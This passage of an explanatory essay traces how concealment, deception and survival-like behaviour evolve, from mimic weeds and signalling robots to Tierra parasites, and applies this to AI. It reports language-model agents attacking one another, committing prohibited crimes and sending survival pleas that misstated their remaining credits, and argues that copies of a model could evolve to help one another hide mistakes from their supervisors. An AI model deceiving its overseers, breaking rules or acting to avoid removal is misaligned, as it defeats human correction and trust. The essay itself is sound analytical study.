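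Barnyard grass, a weed of rice paddies, provides some of the best genetic evidence. The common form sprawls along the ground and has red stems. Another form grows upright with green stems, and farmers find it hard to distinguish from rice, particularly as a seedling. Zhejiang University's *Genomic sequencing on hardy weeds provides evidence on crop mimicry* (2019) sequenced 328 samples from the Yangtze basin and estimated that the mimics diverged from the common form around 1,000 years ago. The mimics were less genetically diverse, as expected if only a few plants had survived the weeding. Low diversity could also mean that a few seeds had colonised a new area, but the study found stronger evidence in the signs of selection in particular regions of the genome.

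Plants can also look different just because they grew in different places. *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry*, an account by one of the researchers, says the team dealt with this by growing more than 800 samples in one experimental paddy, with three plantings of each, and repeating the trial the next year with about 250 of them. Differences that persist when the plants share a field are likely to be inherited.

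The evidence that hand weeding was responsible is more circumstantial. The estimated date falls around the Song dynasty, when the population was growing rapidly and the Yangtze region was becoming China's economic centre. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight* (2019), Kenneth Olsen, a biologist who worked on the study, says that common barnyard grass is a major weed in the United States, but the mimic has never become widespread in the country's main rice region. He suspects this is because American rice farmers use machines instead of weeding by hand.

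Experiments can apply this selection directly. Guy Coleman's thesis, *Opportunities and constraints for image-based weed recognition in large-scale production systems* (2024), reports that two generations of selection for ryegrass that resembled wheat produced an inherited change in the plants' shape. The heritability was 0.43, meaning offspring keep, on average, about 43% of the difference between the selected parents and the population they came from. GROW's *Weed Look-Alikes Could Pose Threat to Camera-Based Weed Detection*, written early in the work, describes greenhouse experiments in which Coleman's team used an image-recognition program as the operator. Coleman expects weeds to evolve ways to evade such programs, as they did with people. Eugene Law, a weed ecologist at Ohio State University, notes that a machine can also use infrared and other signals that the human eye misses.

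Changing the trait that a test looks for can defeat a fixed disguise. *Predictive models and wild progenitor-derived introgression lines dissect the population dynamics* reports field trials with weedy rice, a close relative of the crop. The researchers bred a line of rice with purple leaf sheaths so that they could select against the weeds in two directions. A weed that blends in with green rice should stand out in a purple crop. Weed resurgence was 59–64% without selection, 16–20% with selection in one direction, and about 4% with selection in both. Ofria's organisms could get past the changed test because they could act differently from one occasion to the next, but a plant cannot easily change the colour of its stem to suit the field.

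Selection for passing an inspection can sometimes produce the quality the inspector wanted. Rye began as a weed of wheat and barley, and McElroy argues that it first came to resemble those crops because farmers removed plants that looked different. Harvesting then favoured rye that held on to its grain, a trait farmers also want in a cereal. Rye outgrew wheat on poor soils and in cold winters, and people began to cultivate it, whereas barnyard grass, which also passed a test of appearance, remained a weed.

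### Concealment without intent

Concealment here means a trait that spread because it kept an inspector from noticing something. Intent to conceal also requires the agent to represent the inspection in some way and act in order to get past it. Ofria was using a convenient shorthand when he told Zimmer that the organisms decided to play dead. An Avida organism is a list of commands, and it can stall without representing an experimenter. Evolution did not plan this behavior either, since it lacks foresight and intentionality, as Lehman and colleagues note.

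A mechanical sorting process can also select for a plant's disguise, even though the plant does not intend to deceive and there is no one to deceive. McElroy describes a vetch with flat seeds that contaminated lentil crops because people could not separate its seeds from the lentils. Vetch seeds are normally rounder. When a botanist crossed the flat-seeded and round-seeded forms, about three-quarters of the second generation had round seeds, the classic pattern for a difference in a single gene.

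Concealment without intent can harm someone who relies on a test as much as intentional concealment can. Whether an agent intends to hide matters more for predicting what will happen when the test changes. Concealment that selection fitted to one test may fail against another, whereas an agent that intends to hide could look for a new way to do so. But success against an unfamiliar test does not prove intent. The bacteria that evolved longer dormancy under ampicillin also survived better under norfloxacin, an antibiotic of a different class, because dormancy happens to protect against both. An agent that learned what a new test measured and changed its behaviour accordingly, before any selection under that test, would be stronger evidence of intent.

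## When do evolved agents deceive one another?

Ofria's filter changed only when he rewrote it, but other agents are harder to mislead because they can evolve to ignore deceptive signals. Experiments in Lausanne, Switzerland, show how misleading signals can still arise and last. Robots evolved them when they were no more closely related to their group than to strangers and each robot competed individually to leave copies. Changing either condition led to signals that helped others find food.

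In *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, Mitri (2009) counts a signal as deceptive if its receivers do worse than if they had not perceived it. Like concealment in the previous experiments, deception in this sense requires no intent.

### Four kinds of colony

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) evolved colonies of ten small robots in a physics simulator and later confirmed that the evolved controllers produced the same behaviour in real robots. The robots searched a three-metre square arena for food. Both the food and a patch of poison gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the coloured paper underneath. Every 50 milliseconds, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison.

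Each robot could also switch on a ring of blue light that the others could see. Robots neither gained nor lost points for using the light. A light at the food could guide other robots there. Only eight of the ten robots could feed at once, and they sometimes pushed each other away, so a robot that attracted others risked losing its place.

A neural network with 30 connections set each robot's speed and direction and switched its light on or off. The robots inherited the strengths of these connections, which were random in the first generation. Each population had 100 colonies and evolved for 500 generations.

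The researchers varied relatedness, the likelihood that interacting agents share the same inherited program. The ten robots in a colony were either clones (relatedness of 1) or a random mixture (relatedness of 0). The researchers also bred either from the 200 best robots out of 1,000 (individual-level selection) or from every robot in the 20 best colonies, including robots that had done badly themselves (group-level selection). They ran each of the four combinations 20 times, along with control runs in which the blue lights did not work.

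In three combinations of relatedness and selection level, Mitri reports that colonies that could signal found food 7% to 17% more efficiently than the controls, which had no lights. The exception was unrelated robots under individual-level selection, which did 4.7% worse than their controls. These robots tended to light up when far from the food, yet in 17 of the 20 populations they still tended to approach blue light.

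Either high relatedness or group-level selection was enough to make signals useful. A robot that lights up at the food may lose its place to another robot, which is a competitor if the two are unrelated and selected individually. If they are clones, the robot that takes the place carries the same program. Under group-level selection, even an unrelated robot that gives up its place leaves no fewer copies of its program as long as its colony still wins, because every member of a winning colony can become a parent.

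When the lights did not work, unrelated robots under group-level selection foraged worse than robots under the other three schemes. Floreano and colleagues attribute this to differences in how efficiently the schemes select. A likely reason is that breeding from a whole colony of unrelated robots copies its worst members along with its best.

### How an accidental cue became misleading

It seems odd that robots would approach a light that others switched on away from the food. Floreano's team suspected that the light had at first been useful by accident. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) tested this idea on unrelated robots under individual-level selection.

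The researchers first made the robots light up at random, half of the time, wherever they were. As the robots got better at finding food and staying there, their lights gathered around it too. After the second generation, blue light was always more concentrated near the food than elsewhere, and after the ninth, the robots were significantly attracted to blue light. The light had become a cue, which is information that an agent gives away without having evolved to do so. A signal, by contrast, has evolved because of its effect on others.

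The researchers then let the use of the light evolve. To measure how much it revealed, they divided each robot's view into four quarters, ranked them by the amount of blue light, and recorded how often the food lay in each. If p₁ is the share of time that the food was in the brightest quarter, p₂ the share for the next brightest, and so on, the information index is

**I = 1 − H / log 4, where H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃ + p₄ log p₄)**

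H is Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. The index is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quarter, and 1 if its place in the ranking never changes. It peaked at 0.12 in generation 16, the same value it would have if, for example, the food were in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time.

This was a modest clue, but it drew crowds to the food, and robots that lit up there began to leave fewer copies. Later generations used their lights less, especially near the food. After generation 52, robots were significantly less likely to light up near the food than near the poison. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near the food, although 11.2% still did so more than half of the time.

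The robots never hid the food's location completely, because selection for hiding it weakened as they succeeded. As the light revealed less, other robots followed it less, so a robot lost less by lighting up near the food. Eventually mutation produced robots that did this about as fast as selection removed them. Mitri and colleagues found some support for this explanation. Selection against lighting up near the food was stronger when the robots were more attracted to light, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in just 11 of the 20 populations.

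They also cut the rate of mutation and recombination to a hundredth from generation 250 onwards. Robots at the food then lit up 8% of the time instead of 12%. The light remained just as informative, however, because the robots had become better at staying near the food, and their greater number there made up for the lower rate of lighting.

Whether this behaviour was deception is debatable. Floreano's team called it deceptive in 2007, and National Geographic covered the 2009 study under the headline *Robots evolve to deceive one another*. But Mitri concluded in the thesis that the robots had evolved only to conceal information, not to deceive each other. The light still weakly indicated where the food was, and the robots with the highest average score were slightly attracted to the light.

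However, the robots did worse with working lights than without them, which fits Mitri's definition of deception. Mitri attributes the loss to the 2.3% of robots most strongly attracted to light or repelled by it, which scored close to zero. But if 2.3% of robots score 0.01 instead of 0.29, the population's average falls by about 2%, only about half of the loss, so some of the other robots were probably misled too. The robots evolved mainly to hide the food, and the lights they used elsewhere made the hiding more effective.

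### Why signalling systems resist change

Populations of clones under group-level selection evolved one of two signalling systems. In 12 of the 20 populations, the clones lit up near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight, they tended to light up near the poison, and in seven of these they avoided blue light. The food signallers scored about a third higher than the poison signallers, but no population switched systems during the last 200 generations.

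A colony that signals poison would need two changes at once to switch to signalling food. If a mutation only makes the robots light up at the food, they still avoid blue light and so drive each other away from the food. If a mutation only makes them approach blue light, they lead each other to the poison. Either change alone lowers the colony's score, so selection removes it before the other can follow.

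Signalling systems were easier to replace when robots used them less often. In the populations that did not switch from signalling poison to signalling food, the poison signallers lit up 82% of the time when they detected poison. The figure was 18% among clones under individual-level selection, where three populations switched, and 24% among unrelated robots under group-level selection, where one did. Robots that seldom signal have less to lose when a mutation disrupts the system.

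Chance can determine which signalling system a population evolves. In *Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities in evolving populations*, Wischmann, Floreano and Keller evolved 20 populations of cloned robots that had two colours of light and could not see food until they were on top of it. In 11 populations, the robots showed one colour at the food and otherwise stayed dark. In the other nine, they also showed the second colour while searching, in effect marking places without food. The populations began to diverge within ten generations, and the difference lasted for all 1,000 generations of the experiment, although the one-colour system was more efficient (an average score of 0.196 against 0.168).

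The ranking reversed when the researchers put ten robots from one population in an arena with ten from another. Scores fell by 44% for robots with one signal but by only 16% for robots with two. None of the populations had evolved alongside robots from another, so selection had not favoured this robustness directly. A signalling system that works well among clones may work much less well when populations mix.

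### Does honesty rise with relatedness?

The 2007 experiment compared only clones and unrelated robots. *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2010) tested five levels of relatedness, with 30 populations at each, all under individual-level selection. Groups now had eight robots, with room for six at the food.

The researchers set relatedness by mixing clones in different proportions. A group with three robots of one type, three of another and two of a third has 56 ordered pairs of sender and receiver. In 14 of these pairs the two robots are clones, so relatedness is 14/56, or 0.25. Six clones and two unrelated robots give 0.54, and seven clones and one unrelated robot give 0.75.

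The researchers measured honesty with the same index as before but left out moments when a robot could see no blue light, so the index measured how reliable the light was when robots saw it. Reliability rose with relatedness (correlation 0.58), and populations with more reliable signals foraged better (correlation 0.84). When the researchers made the robots blind to blue light, relatedness no longer had a significant effect on foraging. This is good evidence that relatedness improved foraging by changing communication, rather than by making selection more efficient in some other way.

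How often robots signalled was a poor guide to their honesty. The total amount of light did not differ significantly with relatedness, because related robots lit up more near the food but less elsewhere. Among clones, populations that used their lights more foraged much better (a correlation of 0.88), but among unrelated robots they foraged worse (−0.49). The relationship was not significant at the three intermediate levels of relatedness.

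The researchers then deducted 0.04 points for each 50-millisecond step in which a robot lit up. With this penalty, signalling increased with relatedness, and populations that signalled more foraged better at relatedness of 0.54 and above. The penalty therefore made signalling frequency more informative. But at relatedness of 0 and 0.25, populations that signalled more still foraged worse. An observer who counted messages between agents without checking where they led could easily mistake frequent signalling for honest signalling.

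### Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton explained in 1964 how selection can favour costly help for relatives. Under Hamilton's rule, helping spreads when

**r × b > c**

Here r is the relatedness between helper and recipient, b is the benefit to the recipient's fitness, and c is the cost to the helper's. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues illustrate the rule in *Evolution of Altruistic Robots* with an example from J. B. S. Haldane. A brother has a relatedness of 1/2, so selection can favour dying for him if the benefit to him is more than twice the cost. For a cousin, whose relatedness is 1/8, the benefit must be more than eight times the cost.

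A robot that honestly lights up at food also helps others at a loss to itself. Suppose that it loses 2 points because of crowding, that the rest of the group gains 6 points in total, and that a robot's copies rise in proportion to its points. Selection favours lighting up when relatedness multiplied by the group's gain exceeds the robot's loss, which here requires a relatedness above one third. At a relatedness of 0.25 the product is 1.5, so selection favours staying dark, while at 0.54 it is about 3.2, so selection favours lighting up.

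*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) tested the rule more precisely than the signalling experiments could. In those experiments, the costs and benefits depended on how the robots jostled for food, whereas this study set them directly. Groups of eight simulated robots pushed food items to a white wall, and one output of each robot's network determined whether the robot kept or shared an item. A robot that kept an item received c points. If it shared the item, it received nothing and the other seven divided b points equally. A robot's score counted only the points it received, with no bonus for helping relatives.

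The experiment combined five levels of relatedness (r) with five ratios of cost to benefit (c/b), and evolved 20 populations for each combination. Sharing became common whenever r was greater than c/b and rare whenever it was smaller. When the two were equal, sharing stayed near its starting level of one half on average but varied widely between populations, as expected from drift.

Hamilton's original derivation assumed that genes have small effects, which was not true of these robots. In the two combinations that Waibel and colleagues examined, more than 40% of test mutations changed a robot's foraging performance by over a quarter. Hamilton's rule still predicted where sharing would evolve. However, the experiment did satisfy another assumption, that benefits add up, because each shared item was worth the same however many others the group shared. Signals often break this assumption, since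 a second light at the food gives the group much less information than the first.

Other tasks gave similar results. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, describe robots that could push small tokens alone for their own benefit or large ones together for the group's benefit. Clones mainly pushed the large tokens, and unrelated robots specialised in the small ones. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, simulated robots without memory foraged in pairs. Clones evolved to help each other, but unrelated partners helped less often than they would have by chance, which means they actively avoided helping.

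### What the experiments leave out

The controllers in the signalling experiments had 30 or 33 connections. Their only memory was a brief trace of having touched food or poison, so a robot could not learn that a particular neighbour's light was misleading. It also could not send honest signals to relatives and false ones to rivals. The experiments show that misleading signals need very little intelligence, but they cannot show how more capable agents would use or resist them.

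The robots' interests conflicted only because they crowded each other at the food. If every robot had had room to feed, an honest light would have done its sender little harm, and selection against it would have been weak. Mitri suggested adding more food sources, which might make a large crowd less attractive than a medium-sized one, but could not predict how this would affect communication.

Conflict can also be more severe than crowding. In another experiment that Floreano and Keller review, predator robots evolved to chase prey robots, which evolved to escape. At one stage, the predators backed against a white wall and waited. Their bodies reflected less infrared light than the wall, so fast-moving prey detected them too late. The prey later evolved a defence, and neither side settled on one strategy.

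Finally, the robots had no reputations and could not punish each other. Unrelated animals can evolve to cooperate if they meet repeatedly, recognise each other and remember what happened. A reputation can replace personal memory, and punishment can remove the advantage of cheating. Waibel and colleagues deliberately excluded these effects by making the robots look identical, starting them in random positions and giving them no memory of past encounters. Floreano and colleagues note that humans communicate cooperatively with non-relatives, and suggest that reciprocity and reputation may explain this. Low relatedness therefore makes deception more likely when nothing else supports honesty, but does not make it inevitable.

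### What could relatedness mean for copies of one AI model?

Copies of an AI model have identical parameters, so it is tempting to treat them as clones with a relatedness of 1. But relatedness measures how similar agents are *compared with the population average*, as Waibel and colleagues explain. In the simplest case,

**r = (G − P) / (1 − P)**

where G is the chance that a partner shares an agent's inherited program, and P is the chance that a random member of the population does. Suppose that two AI models each make up half of a population, so P is 0.5. If agents meet at random, G is also 0.5 and relatedness is 0, even though half of all meetings are between copies. If 90% of an agent's partners are copies of the same model, relatedness is 0.8. If the whole population runs one model, P is 1 and the formula has no answer, because there are no competing variants for selection to choose between.

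Whether agents evolve to deceive one another also depends on what selection copies. Suppose 100 agents run the same model with different prompts, and a program keeps and rewrites the prompts that earn the most. The prompts are then what is inherited, and they compete with one another. If they are unrelated, a prompt that misleads other agents can spread and displace those agents' prompts, even though all the agents run the same model.

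Even with a relatedness of 1, the cloned robots used their lights at random in the first generation and signalled reliably only after selection had acted on groups of clones. Likewise, if developers train a model by rewarding it for beating others and then deploy many copies as a team, the copies do not become honest with each other just because they are identical. A capable model might recognise a copy of itself and decide to cooperate, but that would result from its reasoning rather than from kin selection.

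Relatedness does not favour honesty towards outsiders either. The people who supervise a team of AI agents do not share the program that the agents inherited. If hiding a mistake from those people helped the team leave more copies of that program, then by Hamilton's rule selection would favour agents that helped each other hide it.

Cazenille, Toquebiau and colleagues (2025) discuss a related problem in *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, where robots continue to learn after deployment. Engineers often give a whole swarm one set of parameters and optimise it centrally, which removes competition between the robots. When robots learn separately and pass parameters to their neighbours, the variants compete to spread through the swarm. Cazenille and colleagues argue that even a slight mismatch between a robot's interests and the group's can then make communication less efficient,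 although high relatedness can partly compensate. If copies of an AI model each learned from their own users, they could diverge in the same way. Their relatedness would then depend on which copies worked together and which ones their developers chose to copy again.

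## What evolves when no one sets a goal?

The Lausanne researchers bred their robots to find food, and misleading signals evolved as a side effect. Open-ended evolution has no score, so the rules of the environment determine which traits help a program reproduce. In the best-known experiment of this kind, evolution soon produced programs that could reproduce only by running their neighbours' code.

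### Tierra

Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, thought that most simulations of evolution could never be open-ended, because the simulator does the copying and fixes in advance what counts as success. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes an experiment in which the organisms were programs that copied themselves. They ran in Tierra, a simulated computer with memory for about 60,000 instructions, and each got a slice of processor time in turn. When programs filled about 80% of the memory, a routine called the reaper began deleting them. It generally deleted older programs first, but programs that caused errors were moved closer to deletion.

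Ray started each run with a single handwritten program of 80 instructions, the ancestor, which could only reproduce. It found its own beginning and end, calculated its length, reserved a block of memory of that size, and ran a copying routine that filled the block one instruction at a time. Tierra caused mutations by occasionally flipping bits.

A program could write only in its own memory, but it could read and run any code nearby. It found routines by searching the surrounding memory for short patterns that marked them. In the ancestor, the patterns marking the copying routine and the program's end differed by one bit. If that bit flipped, the program measured itself as only 45 instructions long, and its offspring lacked the copying routine. Such an offspring could not reproduce alone, but near an intact program it could find the neighbour's copying routine and use that to copy itself.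 Parasites of this kind typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

Over about a billion instructions, the following types appeared:

| Program | Length in instructions | How it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Ran its own copying routine |
| Parasite | 45 | Ran a neighbour's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Copied itself, while the 45-instruction parasite died out around it |
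| Second parasite | 51 | Ran the resistant host's routine |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Copied itself, and used parasites' processor time to make more copies |
| Social program | 61 | Copied itself only when next to similar programs |
| Cheater | 27 | Sat between social programs and intercepted control as it passed between them |

The hyper-parasite exploited the parasite's dependence on other programs' code. When a parasite ran the hyper-parasite's copying routine, control passed to code that replaced the parasite's record of its own position and length with the hyper-parasite's, and never returned to the parasite's code. From then on, the parasite's processor time produced copies of the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites to extinction.

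Ray tested some of these relationships by putting selected programs together in a fresh memory. The 45-instruction parasite coexisted indefinitely with the ancestor, but it soon disappeared when placed between two resistant hosts. Ray told the University of Delaware Messenger that the variety of types had surprised him.

Ray attributed the social programs to the uniform population that the hyper-parasites left behind, in which neighbours were close relatives. But relatedness, as defined for the robots, compares partners with the population average, so uniformity alone does not raise it. A simpler explanation may be that relying on neighbours carried little risk because nearly all of them contained the pattern a program needed. Ray also noted that sharing patterns helped the social programs become 24% shorter than the ancestor, which made them faster to copy.

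### Why free-riding paid

The ancestor's copying loop took 10 processor steps per instruction, and each reproduction after the first took 813 steps. A parasite with 35 fewer instructions would therefore need about 350 fewer steps, or about 463. If all programs get equal processor time, the parasite would reproduce about 1.75 times as fast as its host.

That advantage lasts only while hosts are common. On these figures, the parasite does better than its host as long as it finds a copying routine within reach on more than about 57% of its attempts. As parasites multiply and hosts become scarce, more searches fail. These failures count as errors, so the reaper deletes parasites sooner and the hosts recover. Ray observed such population cycles.

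The parasite's speed advantage also depended on how Ray shared out processor time. If each program's slice were proportional to its length, the parasite would get 56% as much time as the ancestor and need 57% as many steps, so its advantage would disappear. Ray's results fit this calculation. Small parasites flourished when the rules favoured short programs, and the shortest self-copying program had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. When the rules favoured neither short nor long programs, lengths stayed near 80 instructions for a long time and then jumped to between 400 and 800. One run that favoured long programs produced some with more than 23,000 instructions. Ray had set no goal for the programs, but his rule for sharing time was a strong selection pressure.

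The parasites harmed their hosts only by competing for space and time, and did not damage their code. They could also preserve variety. When Ray started with hosts of 20 different lengths, only eight lengths remained after 30 million instructions. With a parasite added at the start, 16 remained, including the parasite.

### Self-copying programs from random code

Ray wrote the first self-copying program by hand. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) began instead with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. In each round, or epoch, their system joined the strings in random pairs, ran each pair as one program, then separated them. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values were working instructions, but these could change any byte in either string. The system never added or removed strings, so a program could spread only by overwriting others.

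In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 epochs. They did so about as often when the researchers turned off random mutation, so programs overwriting one another supplied enough variation. The programming language mattered a great deal. No self-copying programs arose in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, where the shortest one the researchers could write took 60 bytes.

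Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that the first self-copying programs arose mainly from interaction between programs rather than random mutation. Some of the same Google researchers revised this conclusion in *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026). They built a detector that could recognise a single self-copying program before it spread. With interaction, the first one appeared after an average of 5 million programs. Drawing random strings took 29 million, but only 450,000 when each byte had an even chance of being a working instruction. John Koza had noticed much earlier that random search could find self-copying programs in the language Lisp, according to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025).

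A self-copying program still needed interaction to spread, because it needs other strings to overwrite. When Knierim and colleagues limited how far programs could combine copied fragments, self-copying programs still appeared but did not take over. Chance can therefore produce the first self-copying program, and selection begins when its copies start to displace other strings. But when Agüera y Arcas and colleagues added one handwritten self-copying program to a random population, a takeover followed within 128 epochs in only 22% of runs.

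### Digital Red Queen

In Core War, a programming game from 1984, programs called warriors fight inside a simulated memory. A warrior can stop a rival by writing a fatal instruction where the rival will run it. Ray doubted that such programs could evolve, because a random change to ordinary machine code nearly always breaks it. Others later evolved warriors by random mutation, mostly in small memories. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) instead used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write and modify the warriors.

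The method starts with one warrior and evolves a second to beat it. Each later round evolves a new warrior to beat all the previous winners. Within a round, the method uses MAP-Elites, which also produced the elbow-walking robot, and sorts warriors by how many parallel processes they start and how much of the memory they use. Digital Red Queen is named after Lewis Carroll's character, who must keep running to stay in the same place.

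The warriors' opponents change, but an explicit rule sets their scores. At each time step, the surviving warriors share a fixed number of points. In a match between two, each gets 1 point if both survive to the end. If one kills the other halfway through, the winner gets 1.5 and the loser 0.5. The score directly rewards staying alive and killing rivals, so aggression in these warriors is not evidence of what evolves without a goal.

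Kumar and colleagues evolved warriors separately against each of 294 human-designed opponents. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied 283 of these opponents, but individually they beat or tied only 28% on average. Evolving warriors against a succession of earlier winners produced more general ones, including one that beat 80% of the human designs. The researchers repeated this process from 96 different starting warriors. Over the rounds, winners from separate runs became more similar in how well they did against different human warriors, but their code did not become more similar. The trend was weak and appeared only when the researchers combined many runs.

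The highest-scoring warriors tended to start many processes while using little of the memory. An opponent has to stop every process to win, so having many makes a warrior hard to kill. Among warriors with few processes, those that spread across more of the memory did better. Kumar and colleagues call this comparison a rough guide because it averages scores earned against different opponents. The same language model rewrote the code in every run, so its tendencies may have contributed to the similarity between runs. A control with rewriting but no selection would show how much they contributed.

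### Selecting for novelty or for difficulty

Other methods replace the usual goal with a criterion besides survival. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed novelty search, which scores an agent by how much its behaviour differs from behaviours already found. A common version measures this difference as the average distance to the most similar behaviours in an archive. In a maze, an agent that reaches a new dead end can score better than one that repeats a route closer to the exit. This helps when the way to the exit first leads away from it.

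Under novelty search, a behaviour loses its advantage as it becomes common, so the method selects against settling on one way of acting. It also does not prevent exploits. A robot that flies through the floor because of a simulator error has done something new, and this is rewarded as a new skill would be unless the researchers design the score to separate the two.

POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer) evolves environments along with the agents in them. Kumar and colleagues cite it as a method that keeps generating both problems and solutions. Rui Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2019, using simulated walkers on obstacle courses. POET alters existing courses and keeps new ones that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It also moves a walker to another course if it does better there than the walker already there. The courses evolve to have a suitable difficulty, but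 the walkers still evolve to make progress across them, so a walker that stayed upright without moving forward would gain little.

### Did a drive to survive evolve?

Any population left to itself will consist of whatever lasted or left copies. Saying that its members have a drive to survive may only restate this. A drive would be a more specific disposition, because an agent with one would try to avoid or remove threats to its existence, including threats that played no part in its selection.

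Tierra's programs do not meet this standard. They could not detect that the reaper was about to delete them, so they could not respond. The resistant hosts had a defence against the 45-instruction parasite, but it failed against a slightly different parasite. Selection also favoured reproduction more than survival. Once programs had filled the memory, most reproduced only once before the reaper deleted them, and a program that survived without reproducing would have left no descendants.

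Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that self-copying programs evolved a form of protection that stayed the same whether or not anything threatened them. In some of their experiments, all the code shared one long memory and the system started running it at random points. Starting partway through a self-copying program usually caused an error. The programs that evolved often had a long stretch of useless code before a short copying loop, probably because this made starting inside the loop less likely. The extra code also slowed their copying.

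Core War provides better evidence of a disposition to survive, because the evolved warriors outlasted human-designed programs they had not faced during selection. But their score rewarded survival, and a program that starts many processes is hard to stop even if it cannot tell that it is under attack. A direct test would be to add a warning that reliably comes before a new kind of attack and check whether warriors respond to it without further selection. A program can be hard to remove without having any drive to prevent its removal, and this distinction matters when forecasting how AI evolving outside human control would react to a new attempt to stop it.

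### Language models in a struggle for resources

Language models can act much more as though they want to survive, but this behavior may not have evolved in the simulation. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put them on a grid where they had to collect energy or die. The agents could share energy, reproduce, or kill others and take their energy. The instructions explained these rules but did not tell the agents to survive.

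In one test, two agents had little energy and there was none to collect. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83% of trials. When the researchers added a sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%. The percentages and their spread fit six trials per condition, which would mean five attacks without the sentence and one with it. The sample is small, but such sensitivity to wording is hard to reconcile with a fixed survival instinct.

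In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure. When the route crossed deadly poison, GPT-4o's compliance fell from 100% to 33%, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time. Refusing may show a preference for survival, but an agent might also refuse because it reasons that it cannot deliver the treasure if it dies on the way.

Neither test involved evolution. The agents could reproduce in other parts of the study, but Masumori and Ikegami describe no heritable differences among them. If every offspring runs the same model with the same basic instructions, even large differences in the number of offspring cannot make the population more aggressive or more cautious. The researchers attribute the behaviour to the human writing the models were trained on.

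In September 2026, Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reported that language models had committed crimes in a virtual world after having time to "evolve" distinct personalities. The underlying study, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues' *Emergence World* (2026), placed ten agents in each of five worlds for 15 days. The agents had to obtain energy to stay alive, and they could steal, punch one another or burn buildings, although the rules prohibited these acts. Four worlds used a single model each, and the fifth mixed all four.

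*EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own account, reports that agents using Gemini 3 Flash committed 683 crimes. Those using Grok 4.1 Fast committed 183 in about four days before they all died. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents committed none, and all ten survived. GPT-5-mini agents committed only two, but they neglected the actions needed for survival and all died within a week.

Agents died in these worlds, but no new ones appeared, although agents could vote to create them and those in the mixed world published a welcome letter to one. Deaths can change which agents remain, but traits can't spread through copying if no agent reproduces. In the single-model worlds, all the agents also ran the same model from the start.

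The differences between worlds are therefore better evidence about the models than about selection. The agents' role descriptions also encouraged some of the conflict. One included the instruction "take what you can", and another recommended physical confrontations. Every world had the same roles, so the roles alone cannot explain why Gemini agents committed hundreds of crimes and Claude agents none, but they may have raised the totals. The figures come from one run per world, although Akkil and colleagues found broadly similar behaviour in repeated runs.

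The agents also did not consistently try to stay alive. In the mixed world, an agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. Claude agents committed no crimes, but they sent at least 18 messages that look like pleas for survival. The senders claimed to have run out of credits when they still had some to spend, and typically said they would shut down without help.

Agents also behaved differently when they lived with agents built on other models. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with one another, but in 0.4% in the mixed world. Claude agents went from no violations to three in 8,168 actions. The mixed world had only three Grok agents and two Claude agents, so their particular roles may account for some of the change. Any influence from their companions came through what the agents saw and remembered during the run, because their models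 stayed the same and they left no offspring.

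## What does ranking agents against one another select for?

Core War's scoring gave a warrior extra points when its rival died. Ranking can have a similar effect even when rivals aren't part of the scoring rule. If a program copies the top half of a population, an agent can get into that half by raising its own score or by lowering the scores of others. Agents can lower others' scores only if they can affect one another, and doing so helps most when there are few of them.

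### When harming a rival pays

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if rare alternatives cannot invade once nearly everyone follows it. The biologist John Maynard Smith's standard analysis assumes an infinite population, where harming one rival makes no difference to the average payoff. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) extends the analysis to finite populations and finds that stable strategies are "spiteful", meaning that an agent acts to lower its competitors' payoffs as well as to raise its own. This spite is stronger in smaller populations.

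The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose that an act costs its author c points and costs one rival d points, in a population of n agents. The rival is one of n − 1 others, so their average falls by d/(n − 1). The author gains on them if

**d / (n − 1) > c**

Suppose one agent harms a rival, which lowers the attacker's score by 1 and the rival's by 8, and every agent otherwise scores 20. Among five agents, the attacker scores 19, the victim 12 and the other three 20. The attacker's rivals average 18, so the attacker is ahead of them, and the harmful act spreads if agents leave copies in proportion to their scores. Among 20 agents, the rivals average about 19.6 and the attacker falls behind. With these numbers, selection favours the act in populations of up to eight.

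Once all five agents in the group attack one rival each at random, each agent loses 1 point by attacking and an average of 8 from being attacked, so it scores 11 instead of 20. An agent that stopped attacking would score 12, but it would still fall behind its rivals, who would be attacked less often and average 13. In a population of 20, an agent that stopped would score 12 against an average of about 11.4 for the others, so peaceful agents would spread. An experimenter who looked only at the ranking could easily miss the damage, because the ranking is the same whether everyone scores 20 or 11.

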